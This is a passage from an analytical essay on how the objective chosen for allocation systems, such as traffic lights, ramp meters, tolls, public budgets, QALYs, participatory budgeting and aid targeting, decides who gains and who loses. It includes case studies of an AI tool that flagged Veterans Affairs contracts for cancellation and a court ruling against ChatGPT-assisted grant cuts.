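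### What a traffic light can minimise

A program that controls traffic lights needs something to minimise, and the obvious candidates favour different people.

| Quantity to minimise | Who tends to gain | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Total vehicle delay | Drivers on busy roads | Bus passengers, drivers on quiet side roads |
| Total person delay | Passengers on full buses | People driving alone |
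| Longest wait | Whoever would otherwise wait longest | The larger number of people on the main road |
| Emissions | People who live near the road | Drivers whose route becomes slower |
| Crashes | People who would otherwise be hurt | Drivers held back to keep traffic smooth |

Suppose a bus carrying 40 people and ten cars carrying one person each reach a junction from different directions, and whoever gets the red light waits half a minute. Stopping the bus causes half a vehicle-minute of delay and stopping the cars causes five, so a controller that counts vehicles stops the bus. If it counts people, stopping the bus causes 20 person-minutes of delay and stopping the cars causes five, so it stops the cars.

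Ma and Zhang (2008) write in *An Efficiency-Equity Solution to the Integrated Corridor Control Problem* that designers of traffic control systems had treated efficiency as the most important measure for over five decades. More recent systems have the same objective or a slight variation on it. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began testing in Pittsburgh in 2012, has each junction plan its green lights to reduce the total delay of approaching vehicles. Google's Green Light suggests new timings to city engineers to reduce stops and therefore emissions. A city that adopted either system would also adopt its objective, unless somebody asked for a different one.

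### Two roads and a quarter of the drivers

A standard kind of example in routing theory shows how the lowest average travel time can require some drivers to have longer trips. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. Road A always takes 1.5 hours. Road B takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes an hour if everyone does. If drivers choose for themselves, they all take road B, because it is faster than road A even when everyone uses it.

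If a controller could assign drivers to roads, the average journey in hours would be

x · x + 1.5 · (1 − x) = x² − 1.5x + 1.5

The average travel time is lowest at x = 0.75, where it is 0.9375 hours, or about 56 minutes. Three quarters of the drivers then take road B and arrive in 45 minutes, 15 minutes sooner than before. The other quarter take road A and need 90 minutes, 30 minutes more than before. No driver would choose road A, since switching to road B would save 45 minutes. Drivers who switch don't consider the delay they cause to everyone already on road B.

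Under the utilitarian rule, the 0.9375-hour plan is best. Under the maximin rule, the best plan keeps everyone on road B, because any plan that uses road A gives someone a 90-minute journey.

In *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, Roughgarden studies this question for networks of any shape, where a traffic assignment counts as optimal if it minimises total travel time. Drivers sent on slower routes can lose far more than each of the others gains. Suppose road A takes 1.99 hours instead of 1.5. Sending one driver in 200 to road A then gives the lowest average travel time. That driver loses about 59 minutes, each of the other 199 gains 18 seconds, and the average journey improves by less than a tenth of a second.

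*Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) objects to judging a plan by its worst-off user, because a single outlier can dominate a worst-case measure however few people suffer. It proposes measuring the average envy among users instead. By an average measure, the plan with the 59-minute loss looks almost perfectly fair, because only one driver in 200 has anyone to envy. That may be a sensible way to compare whole networks, but it would be a poor justification to give that driver, who loses 59 minutes to save other people 18 seconds.

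Minimising the longest journey avoids such cases, and it need not make the average journey much longer. Correa and co-authors prove that when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, and everyone has the same start and destination, some plan that minimises the longest journey gives all drivers equal travel times. The average journey is then at most a third longer than the lowest possible, and in the original example it is about 7% longer. With more complicated travel-time formulas, drivers' journeys can be unequal even under a plan that minimises the longest one. Finding such a plan for a large network is also computationally hard.

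A compromise is to minimise total travel time but refuse to send anyone on a long detour. Jahn, Möhring and Schulz, in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, tested this on real road networks. Their plans performed better than letting drivers choose their own routes and were fairer than the unrestricted optimum. Schulz (2006), in *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, shows theoretically that the method is efficient and fair when the planner measures detours by the travel times that would arise if drivers chose freely.

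With only the two original roads, a 10% limit on detours rules out road A and achieves nothing. But suppose there is a third road that always takes 66 minutes. The best plan within the limit sends 45% of drivers there, and their journeys take only 6 minutes longer than in the free-for-all. The others need just 33 minutes on road B, and the average falls to 48. Whether the plan is fair depends on whether drivers on the third road should compare their journeys with those in the free-for-all or with those on road B, which take half as long. The detour limit, as Schulz defines it, uses the first comparison.

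Commuters also make the same trip repeatedly. If each driver takes road A one day in four, everyone spends 3.75 hours on the road over four days instead of 4. Over those four days, the lowest-average plan is a Pareto improvement over leaving everyone on road B. The remaining problem is getting people to take their turn on road A.

### The Twin Cities turn off their ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic light at a freeway entrance that lets cars on a few at a time. Long waits don't rotate among ramps, so people who live near a slow one wait there every day. Minnesota first tried metering around the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and Saint Paul in 1969, and by 2000 it had about 430 meters along 210 miles of freeway.

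The control program divided each freeway into zones that ended at a bottleneck, and tried to let no more cars into a zone than could leave it. Michalopoulos and colleagues give its central equation:

M + F = X + B + S − (A + U)

M and F are the cars entering from metered local ramps and from other freeways. X is the number leaving by exits, B is the number the bottleneck can carry, and S is any spare room in the zone. A and U are the cars already arriving along the freeway and from ramps without meters. If the bottleneck can carry 4,000 cars an hour, 1,500 leave by exits, 3,500 arrive along the freeway, 500 come from unmetered ramps and there is no spare room, the meters can admit 1,500. If 2,000 want to get on, the queues grow by 500 cars an hour. The equation does not include how long drivers have waited.

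streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014), by the transport researcher David Levinson, describes how this became the main transport controversy of 2000. Some commuters were waiting 20 minutes or more at a ramp. Dick Day, a state senator from outside the metered area, campaigned to switch off every meter. The engineers were sure that this would be "catastrophic", and they didn't regard ramp delay as an important measure so long as total delay fell. Their chief ramp-meter engineer told a newspaper that drivers with no faster alternative should "change jobs or change houses". In May 2000 the state legislature ordered a shutdown.

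Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compares five weeks of data collected with the meters on, starting September 11, with five weeks collected during the shutdown, which lasted from October 16 to December 8. The consultants excluded the first week of the shutdown to give drivers time to adjust. They measured traffic on four corridors, scaled the results up to the region, and surveyed about 1,500 travellers by telephone.

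Without ramp meters, freeway traffic volume fell by 9%. The average wait of 2.3 minutes at metered ramps disappeared, but driving a typical nine-mile stretch took 2.5 minutes longer, an increase of 22%. Travel times became almost twice as unpredictable. Crashes rose from 261 to 476. The consultants expected 377 even with the meters on, because the second period had worse weather and shorter days, so the shutdown accounts for a 26% increase over that expected number.

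They then estimated what the meters did for the region in a year.

| Annual effect of the meters | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Routine travel time saved | 25,121 hours | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay avoided | 2.6 million hours | $25.4 million |
| Crashes avoided | 1,041 | $18.2 million |
| Emissions avoided | 1,161 tons | $4.1 million |
| Extra fuel used | 5.5 million gallons | −$8.0 million |
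| Total | | $40.0 million |

On ordinary days, the meters saved only 25,121 hours of delay a year, or about 100 hours per working day for the whole region, although the engineers had defended them as a way to reduce total delay. Nearly all the benefit came from less unexpected delay and fewer crashes. The study valued an hour of unexpected delay at a little under $10, the same as any other hour, although according to the study such delay is typically valued at three times as much. Tripling the value would raise the total benefit to about $91 million, and ignoring unexpected delay would reduce it to about $15 million. Both figures are well above the meters' annual cost of $2.6 million.

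The total doesn't show who was made worse off, though. In *Ramp Meters on Trial*, Levinson, Zhang and colleagues (2002) compared trips on Route 169 with and without the meters. Metering helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. A driver going 20 miles regains the time lost at the ramp many times over, but a driver going two miles doesn't. The consultants' final report also lists, as possible disadvantages of metering, that it is unfair to people who live near the city centres and that it encourages longer trips.

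Travellers' opinions followed the same pattern. Cambridge Systematics found that people with the longest trips were the most likely to say that traffic had got worse during the shutdown. Support for returning to the old system fell from about 20% to 10%, while support for changing the system rose from about 60% to 70%. Support for keeping the meters off stayed at about 20%.

### A limit on waiting

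The state changed the program in 2002. The new one was still designed to get as much traffic as possible through the freeway, but it also limited how long drivers waited at the ramp meters. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* gives the limits as four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways.

Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated both programs on two freeways, using traffic from six days during the shutdown. These are some of the waits, in minutes, for one afternoon on Route 169.

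| Entrance | Average, old program | Average, new program | Longest, old program | Longest, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley View Road | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Highway 7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Betty Crocker Drive | 7.5 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.0 |
| Highway 55 westbound | 9.9 | 0.2 | 22.2 | 0.6 |

Under the old program, drivers entering from Highway 55 waited nearly ten minutes on average so that traffic on Route 169 could keep moving, while those entering at Valley View Road waited about 20 seconds. The new program nearly eliminated the wait at Highway 55 but doubled the average wait at Highway 7, where the longest wait was still well over the limit.

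The limit increased total delay, counting freeway and ramps together, by between 31% and 70% on five of the six simulated days and more than doubled it on the worst one. On four of the six days, total delay was also higher than with no meters at all, so by that measure the compromise was worse than either alternative. The new program did reduce stops on the freeway compared with no meters, which may prevent some crashes.

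Some of this delay came from the software and some from the limit on waiting times. Michalopoulos and colleagues expected better settings to reduce delay substantially if the state relaxed the maximum wait slightly. The U.S. Department of Transportation later summarised a field test in which a newer metering strategy improved traffic on both the ramps and the main road, compared with an older stratified strategy. Better engineering can therefore help drivers on both, but once no further improvements are possible, a shorter wait at Highway 55 will still mean more delay for other drivers.

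The public seems to have accepted the change. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), the share of commuters who wanted the meters shut down completely fell from 21% in 2000 to about 14% in 2001, when the state was running them less strictly. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Ramp meters* lists the same two limits as current goals for its 433 meters.

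The shutdown is unusually good evidence of what ramp meters do. It has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study, since there was no comparison city and the seasonal correction depends on crash patterns from earlier years. The consultants also had to guess where the missing 9% of freeway traffic went, and thought it had probably moved to other times of day or to streets they weren't monitoring. A longer experiment with comparison cities could fix these problems.

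An experiment of this kind can establish that one rule delays a Highway 55 driver by ten minutes and saves many other people a little time each. It cannot show which program is better, because the old one does better on total time and the new one on the longest wait, and the data give no reason to prefer either measure. Zhang and Levinson, in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, call minimising total travel time the "most efficient but least equitable" solution and propose a weighted total as a compromise. One could, for instance, square each wait, so that a single 20-minute wait counts as much as 400 one-minute waits.

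The experiment still narrowed the dispute. People who believed the meters did nothing were wrong, and so were the engineers who expected a catastrophe.

### Paying with money

Most systems that count minutes treat all minutes alike, although some trips are more urgent than others. Drivers would exaggerate if a controller asked them how urgent their trips were. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, cite a theorem behind this difficulty. If people may have any preferences over three or more outcomes, a one-off allocation method that never rewards lying and never picks an outcome that everyone could improve on must be a random dictatorship. Such a method draws a person by lot and gives that person their favourite outcome.

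Charging drivers can solve this problem, because people who say their trip is urgent then have to pay for it. If a quarter of the drivers on the two original roads would pay $8 to save an hour and the rest would pay $20, a controller who wants a quarter of the traffic on road A can charge $10 for road B. Road B is then 45 minutes faster, which is worth $6 to the first group and $15 to the second, so the first group takes road A. The average journey falls to 0.9375 hours, and the controller doesn't have to order anyone onto either road.

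The toll works perfectly if the first group is in less of a hurry. If its members are simply poorer, they take the slow road every day, however urgent their trips are. Willingness to pay depends on money as well as need, as with the rich household's bid for a spare towel.

The same problem arises when a planner uses willingness to pay to compare projects. Suppose a new junction saves 100 rich drivers six minutes each and costs 150 poorer drivers six minutes each. At $40 an hour for the rich drivers and $20 for the others, the gain is $400 and the loss is $300, so the project passes although it wastes five hours of people's time. A planner can prevent this by using one value for everyone's time, as Cambridge Systematics did when it priced the hours that the meters saved. (Public budgeting has a more general device, which gives extra weight to poorer people's gains.)

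How the city uses the toll money matters at least as much as who pays it. Drivers on road B save 15 minutes, worth $5 to them, but pay $10. Drivers on road A lose time worth $4. Before the revenue is spent, then, all the drivers are worse off. The toll raises an average of $7.50 per driver, and if the city gives every driver an equal share, those on road A come out $3.50 ahead and those on road B $2.50 ahead. Every driver, including the poorer ones, gains by their own valuation. This is a strong reply to the claim that tolls must hurt the poor, but it depends on the city returning the money, and some people would still object to a road where the rich always go first.

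Voters have been slow to accept tolls. The economist William Vickrey first worked out the idea of congestion pricing in 1952, for New York's subway, yet Elokda and colleagues count only a handful of major cities that charge for congestion. Manhattan began charging drivers in January 2025. Its peak toll was $9, reduced from a planned $15 after protests and lawsuits that were partly about people in the outer boroughs who depend on their cars. Express lanes that drivers can pay to use are nicknamed "Lexus lanes", but they have met less opposition because the free lanes are still there.

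### Paying with turns

Elokda and colleagues want drivers to bid for places in a freeway's priority lanes with credits called karma instead of money. Nobody can buy or sell karma, so a rich driver starts with no advantage. Each day, the highest bidders get in and give up karma, which the system shares among all the users at the end of the day. A driver who gives way today therefore has more to bid with tomorrow.

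A two-day version shows why people might bid honestly. The priority lanes have room for half of the drivers, and each driver gets one token to use on either day. On any day a trip has an even chance of being urgent or not. Entering the priority lanes is worth h on an urgent day and l on an ordinary one. Suppose a driver's first day is ordinary. In the case most favourable to cheating, nobody else bids that day, so using the token brings l for certain. Everyone else then bids on the second day, and a driver who has kept the token has half a chance of getting in. The trip is worth (h + l)/2 on average, so keeping the token is worth (h + l)/4. That beats l whenever

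h > 3l

If an urgent trip is worth 5 and an ordinary one 1, the driver gets 1.5 on average by waiting and only 1 by pretending to be in a hurry. When the difference is smaller, honesty is still the best response as long as everyone else is honest.

On the two roads, such a scheme could get everyone to take road A about one day in four and let them choose the day. This would keep the gain in average travel time without giving the same people the long journeys every time. For commuters who make the same trip every day, it seems clearly better than the toll if one thinks income shouldn't affect who arrives first. Karma is less useful to a visitor who drives into the city once a year, because they have few later trips to use it on.

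Karma also builds in a particular standard of fairness. Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the scheme maximises Nash welfare over the long run, with each person's benefits measured from a benchmark such as having no priority lanes. The scheme compares the urgency of a trip only with that of the same person's other trips. A driver who is late once a month can save credits and go first on that day, but one who is late every morning can't. This seems right if the second driver oversleeps, but a home-care nurse with urgent calls every day would have the same difficulty. For such cases, the scheme allows the planner to give some users greater rights of access. The planner then has to decide who qualifies, which brings back the comparison between people that the credits were meant to avoid.

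### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools asked for help with their buses, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied two kinds of optimisation. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe both in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). The first redesigned the bus routes. The district used the new routes to run 50 fewer buses, saving about $5 million a year while maintaining the quality of service for students.

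The second determined school start times. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times, so a staggered timetable needs fewer buses. The timetable also affects who has to get up early. The district wanted to hold down transport costs, start high schools later for teenagers' sleep and health, and avoid sending young children home late in the day. These aims conflict because they depend on the same buses, and the software showed officials how much of one they would have to give up to get more of another.

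In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the reform of start times. Under the new timetable, nearly all high-school students would have started after 8 a.m., compared with about a quarter before. But most schools' hours would have changed, and some elementary schools would have started at 7:15. Parents protested about childcare, work and bedtimes, and the district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month but kept the bus routes.

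The routes were an easier case because the children arrived at school as before and the district paid less, so hardly anyone had a reason to complain. The timetable let some families sleep more by making others sleep less. The committee had voted for priorities that sounded reasonable, and families then saw how those priorities affected their own mornings. Shalizi had worried about this problem when he considered letting citizens vote on summaries of an economic plan.

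The protest doesn't prove that the new timetable was worse than the old one. Parents who faced a 7:15 start knew at once what they would lose, while a teenager who might have slept an hour longer was less likely to turn up at a meeting. Keeping the old hours was also an allocation that left some people worse off, but nobody had to defend it in public that December.

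## Evidence from public budgets

A traffic planner can compare options in minutes, but a finance ministry choosing between road repairs, hospital wards and flood walls has no common unit until someone chooses one. Economists usually use money, health economists use a unit of their own, and some cities let residents vote.

### A bypass or a bus route

Cost-benefit analysis expresses a project's effects in money and compares the benefits with the costs. When an effect has no market price, economists estimate what people would pay for it, often from how they behave. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra £200 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they accept £2 million for one expected death, so an analyst might value a crash barrier that prevents one death at £2 million.

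What people will pay depends on what they have, as it does with road tolls. Distributional weights are a correction for this. The analyst multiplies each person's gain or loss by

weight = (average income / person's income)^p

Suppose the average income is £30,000 and a council can afford one of two ways to improve travel into town. Each costs £800,000, which taxpayers on average incomes will pay. A bypass is worth £1.5 million to drivers who earn £60,000, and a bus route is worth £1 million to passengers who earn £15,000. With a power of 1, the drivers' weight is one half and the passengers' weight is 2.

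| Power p | Bypass (£ million) | Bus route (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.61 | 2.46 |
| 1.4 | 0.57 | 2.64 |

Without weights, the council builds the bypass. With a power of 1, the bypass is worth less than it costs and the bus route is clearly better. The ranking changes at a power of about 0.29, so councillors who disagree about whether the power should be 1 or 1.4 can still agree on the bus route.

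For small changes in income, these weights rank projects exactly as the α family of welfare functions does, with p in place of α. A power of 0 ranks projects by the total money gained, and a power of 1 ranks them by Nash welfare applied to incomes. A utilitarian wants p to match how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer, which is partly a factual question. Someone who thinks the poor have a stronger claim than the rich to the same gain in well-being will want a higher p than the utilitarian does, whatever that rate is.

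Critics of weights point out that giving people cash would often be better. With a power of 1, the bus route would pass even if it cost £1.9 million, although it is worth only £1 million to its passengers. The passengers would rather have £1.5 million in cash, which would also save taxpayers £400,000. This is a good argument if the government will hand over the cash. A transport department usually can't, and if nobody else does, rejecting the route leaves the passengers with nothing.

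### What governments tell their analysts

British guidance supports using weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which government departments must follow for significant spending, gives the formula above with a power of 1.3 and uses median incomes adjusted for household size and make-up. Analysts who apply the weights must also show the unweighted results, so ministers can see how the weights change them.

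The Treasury describes the power of 1.3 as an estimate based on a review of international evidence. But discounting, which gives future benefits less weight than present ones, depends partly on the same power, because people in the future will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* sets it at 1.0 while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The evidence narrows the range, but officials still have to choose a value within it. For a household on a quarter of the median income, a power of 1.0 gives a weight of 4, and a power of 1.3 gives about 6.

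London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes the analytical foundations as consistent with earlier editions, but the emphasis has changed somewhat. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes a stronger steer towards using weights where they are relevant. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* had criticised an over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios, which divide a project's benefits by its costs. The new edition tells analysts not to reject a project just because its ratio falls below some threshold. A ratio below 1 may still be acceptable if the project has large benefits that nobody can price. Analysts can then work out how much those benefits would have to be worth to justify the cost, and judge whether that value is plausible.

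HM Treasury also forbids using these scores to compare proposals with different objectives. The council could compare the bypass with the bus route, because both would get people into town, but it couldn't use the scores to compare either with a clinic. An AI system dividing a whole national budget would need some common score, which the Treasury deliberately doesn't provide.

American guidance has changed direction twice. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes how a November 2023 version replaced the 2003 text and applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The new version allowed agencies to use weights with a power of 1.4, except for risks of death, because agencies already put the same value on every life. The office rescinded that version, including the weights, in early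 2025 after a change of president.

Experts disagreed too. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights make a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare at any income. But according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the experts the government asked to review the draft thought its changes on distribution were ill-advised. One reviewer, Cordes, was more favourable to revision, with caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) discusses problems with models and data. These problems matter because an agency can't weight a rule's effects on poor households if it doesn't know which households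 will bear the costs.

### A year of healthy life

Health services often avoid putting a price on life by using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To rate a condition in between, researchers can ask people how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with it. An answer of six gives a rating of 0.6. A drug that gives someone five more years with that condition produces 3 QALYs, and the health service can compare its cost per QALY with that of a hip replacement. A QALY counts the same for rich and poor, so the rich household's larger bid no longer matters.

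The main objection to QALYs is that they disadvantage disabled people. Suppose two patients need the same life-saving operation and each would then live ten more years. One has a permanent disability, so each of that patient's years is weighted at 0.6. Saving that patient produces 6 QALYs and saving the other produces 10, so a system told to maximise QALYs with only one operating slot would let the disabled patient die.

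Defenders reply that health services mostly use QALYs, averaged over all patients, to decide which treatments to fund, not to choose between individual patients. That answers the operating-slot example, but it doesn't help much when a drug extends the lives of people who all have the disabling condition, because their average rating is low too.

A better reply is that a low rating also makes it more valuable to treat the condition. At 0.6, restoring someone to full health for ten years produces 4 QALYs. Many disabled people rate their own lives higher than the public does. If researchers used a rating of 0.9, saving the disabled patient's life would produce 9 QALYs, but a cure would produce only 1. The same rating determines the value of keeping disabled people alive and of improving their health, so changing it to raise one value lowers the other.

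A health service can avoid this by counting every added year of life as a full year, whatever the patient's condition. The two patients then have equal claims to the operation. However, a drug that gives someone ten more years with the disability then scores the same as one that gives ten more years in full health, which seems wrong to the person choosing between them. Some analysts report both measures, but somebody still has to decide what to do when the two rank treatments differently.

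### Sixty voters against forty

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 100 and ten projects to choose from, each costing 20. Sixty voters approve the five sports projects, and the other forty approve the five library projects. If the city funds projects in order of votes, the five sports projects, with 60 votes each, use up the whole budget.

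The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget, here 1. A project can win only if its supporters have enough left to pay for it, and they split the cost as equally as possible. Each of the sixty sports voters pays 1/3 per project, so they can afford three projects, while each of the forty library voters pays 1/2 and they can afford two.

If a voter's benefit is the number of winning projects they approved, the total benefit is 300 under the vote count and 260 under Equal Shares. This loss of about 13% is called the price of fairness. Nash welfare also selects three sports projects and two library projects here, though it doesn't always select the same plan as Equal Shares. Maximin ranks that plan equal to one with two sports projects and three library projects.

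*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* notes that the method may leave money unspent, so organisers usually run it with a larger notional budget. In April 2023 the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first to use the method, with a million złoty for environmental projects. Each of the 6,586 voters had a share of about 151 złoty, which the organisers raised to 313 so that more of the money would be spent. A project that cost 50,000 złoty then lost because its supporters had 49,998 left after paying for other winners.

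Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, recalculated the result as if the town had simply counted votes.

| Wieliczka, 2023 | Vote count | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 23 | 30 |
| Voters with none of their choices funded | 28% | 18% |
| Funded choices per voter | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 6.1 km | 3.4 km |

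Here Equal Shares did better even on the average number of choices funded. When projects are chosen by vote count regardless of cost, an expensive project with slightly more votes can push out several cheap ones. But counting projects treats a flower bed as equal to a park, and a voter who cares how much money goes to their choices might prefer the other result.

Some of the researchers who made this comparison also helped develop the method, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recalculated 35 votes that the city had decided with a version of the usual method. Equal Shares was fairer on every measure studied, but total satisfaction was slightly lower. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023), which analyses a larger library of past votes, also finds Equal Shares considerably fairer. It adds that cities using a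 proportional rule could often stop dividing projects by district or category, which would increase voters' overall benefit. All these comparisons use the original ballots, although people might have proposed or supported different projects under another rule.

Aarau in Switzerland used Equal Shares in 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), the method funded 17 projects, compared with 7 under the usual rule, and every district got something. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025), an enthusiastic review, reports that even voters who didn't win found such methods fairer. However, 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 answered the one after it, and people annoyed by the outcome may have been less likely to reply.

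Equal Shares can reject what most people want. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds that it tends to choose more projects but less popular ones, and often drops one of the four most popular. A city that needs an expensive bridge could end up with many small projects, such as benches, instead. The method also gives a voter whose street floods the same claim on the budget as one who would like a mural. Only people who vote get a share, and in Aarau 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted.

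Organisers can build in other considerations. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a Swiss arts committee of 38 residents that divided 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposals. Each member had an equal budget to spend according to their own preferences, and groups of members spent separate budgets on eight kinds of public benefit. The members set the weights of those eight budgets. This seems a sensible way for people who disagree about the criterion to share control over it, at least in a group this small.

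### How many people, and how much each

Wieliczka's voters started with a fixed budget and a price for each project. A government designing a new benefit also has to choose how many people to support, how much to give each, and how much to spend finding out who needs help. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call these choices meta-design and simulate them using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households.

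In their simulation, a programme pays $100 a year, adjusted for local prices, to the households that a model predicts are poorest. The model needs a short survey of each household, at $13 per survey. With a million dollars, the programme could pay 10,000 households without surveying anyone, or survey 20,000 households and pay 7,400.

The best balance between surveys and payments depends on what counts as success. If the aim is to reach as many people as possible below a poverty line of $3 a day, a typical programme already divides its spending about right. Such a programme has data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%. As its budget grows, it should expand surveys and payments together.

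Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then replace the poverty line with a standard formula from development economics, again from the α family, with α = 3 applied to consumption. Under this formula, $100 does about seven times as much good for somebody living on $500 a year as for somebody living on $1,000, although both are below the poverty line, so distinguishing between them becomes much more important. The typical programme should now spend more on surveys and less on payments, and a new programme should spend much of its initial budget on surveys. An official who switched from one measure to the other would have to redesign the programme, even though both measures favour the poor and the households are the same.

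Under the second measure, with data on 20% of households, the typical programme would do more good by making larger payments to fewer people. When the budget is small, it is best to make large payments to a small group. As the budget grows, the best choice at some point switches abruptly to smaller payments for many more people. This may be because a programme with little data can identify only a few of the poorest households, so each further recipient is likely to be less poor. The abrupt switch disappears when the planner can also change the number of surveys.

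*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* compares aid to individually assessed people with aid to whole groups, such as everyone in the poorest villages. Helping whole groups works better when budgets are small, data is expensive, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. In the German employment records that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also study, most of the benefit from prediction comes from information about a job seeker's past dealings with the agency, so a simple rule might do nearly as well as an elaborate model.

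An agency that asks an AI system only to choose the recipients has already made these other decisions, perhaps without noticing. If the payment is fixed at $100, an optimiser can find the best 7,400 households to pay, while officials never learn that 3,700 payments of $200 would have done more good. The simulations can show officials what they are giving up, but only with a stated goal and reasonable cost figures.

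### The contracts that an AI tool called "munchable"

In February 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, has about 76,000 contracts. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code of an AI tool used to review them by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work on March 17 and finished a first version of the tool the next day. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them.

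Lavingia told the language model to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", services that the department's own staff could easily take over, and contracts related to diversity programmes. ProPublica published parts of these instructions with comments from experts, who found many faults.

Some of the errors were factual. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. In one case, it found no information about a contract, treated the work as administrative and flagged it. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

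A newer model that read every page would probably not have flagged the ceiling lifts. It would still have had to classify internet contracts without a definition of what "directly" supports patient care. The tool flagged several of these contracts as too far removed from treating patients. Much of what a hospital buys supports care indirectly, since a surgeon depends on people who clean instruments, keep records and pay bills. Judging each contract separately by how close it is to a patient misses that dependence.

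The tool flagged more than 500 contracts on the ground that staff could do the work. But the department had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut around 80,000 jobs, so bringing the work in-house was unrealistic. In addition, all the corrections for past errors in the tool's instructions dealt with cases where it had flagged too few contracts.

The department defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Its press secretary said employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. He also said the department wouldn't cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia admitted mistakes but said staff later corrected the dollar values and nobody cancelled a contract without human review.

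Human review is a safeguard if reviewers have time to do it. Employees told ProPublica that in earlier rounds, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had little time to defend a contract. One recalled having a few hours, and an internal email from that period limited each justification to 255 characters. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This doesn't establish that the tool caused the cancellations. The department reported cancelling nearly 600 contracts in all. According to ProPublica, Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655 and complained that the official lists were inaccurate.

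Lavingia published the code, which let outsiders see and criticise the criterion. Publishing it also prompted contractors to message him asking how to avoid being cut. Department officials declined to say whether they would keep using the tool. If they kept using it, contractors could learn to put the words "direct patient care" on the first page.

### A court rejects a criterion

DOGE also used ChatGPT to choose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel in April 2025, looking for those related to diversity, equity and inclusion. On May 7, 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. According to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), she ordered the agency to restore the grants and barred the government from moving the money, more than $100 million, to other uses.

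*Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (The Washington Post, 2026) reports that Judge McMahon found DOGE had discriminated by viewpoint and had no authority to cancel the grants. Better software would not have made the cuts lawful, because a model that sorted every grant without error would have applied the same unlawful criterion more thoroughly.

The government argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Judge McMahon disagreed, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project" (quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*).

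## Evidence from the allocation of work and workers

Governments use software to decide where refugees will live and which unemployed people get a training course. Employers use it to assign tasks, shifts and rides. Unlike contracts and grants, the people being assigned have preferences about where they go and what they do, but most of the programs ignore those preferences.

### Where to send refugees

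Many countries assign refugees to a place when they arrive. In the United States, according to *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2019), nine voluntary agencies divide the arrivals among themselves, and each places families within its own network. They place families who have relatives in the country near those relatives. For everyone else, officers look at nationality, family structure and medical needs, and ask whether a local office can take the case.

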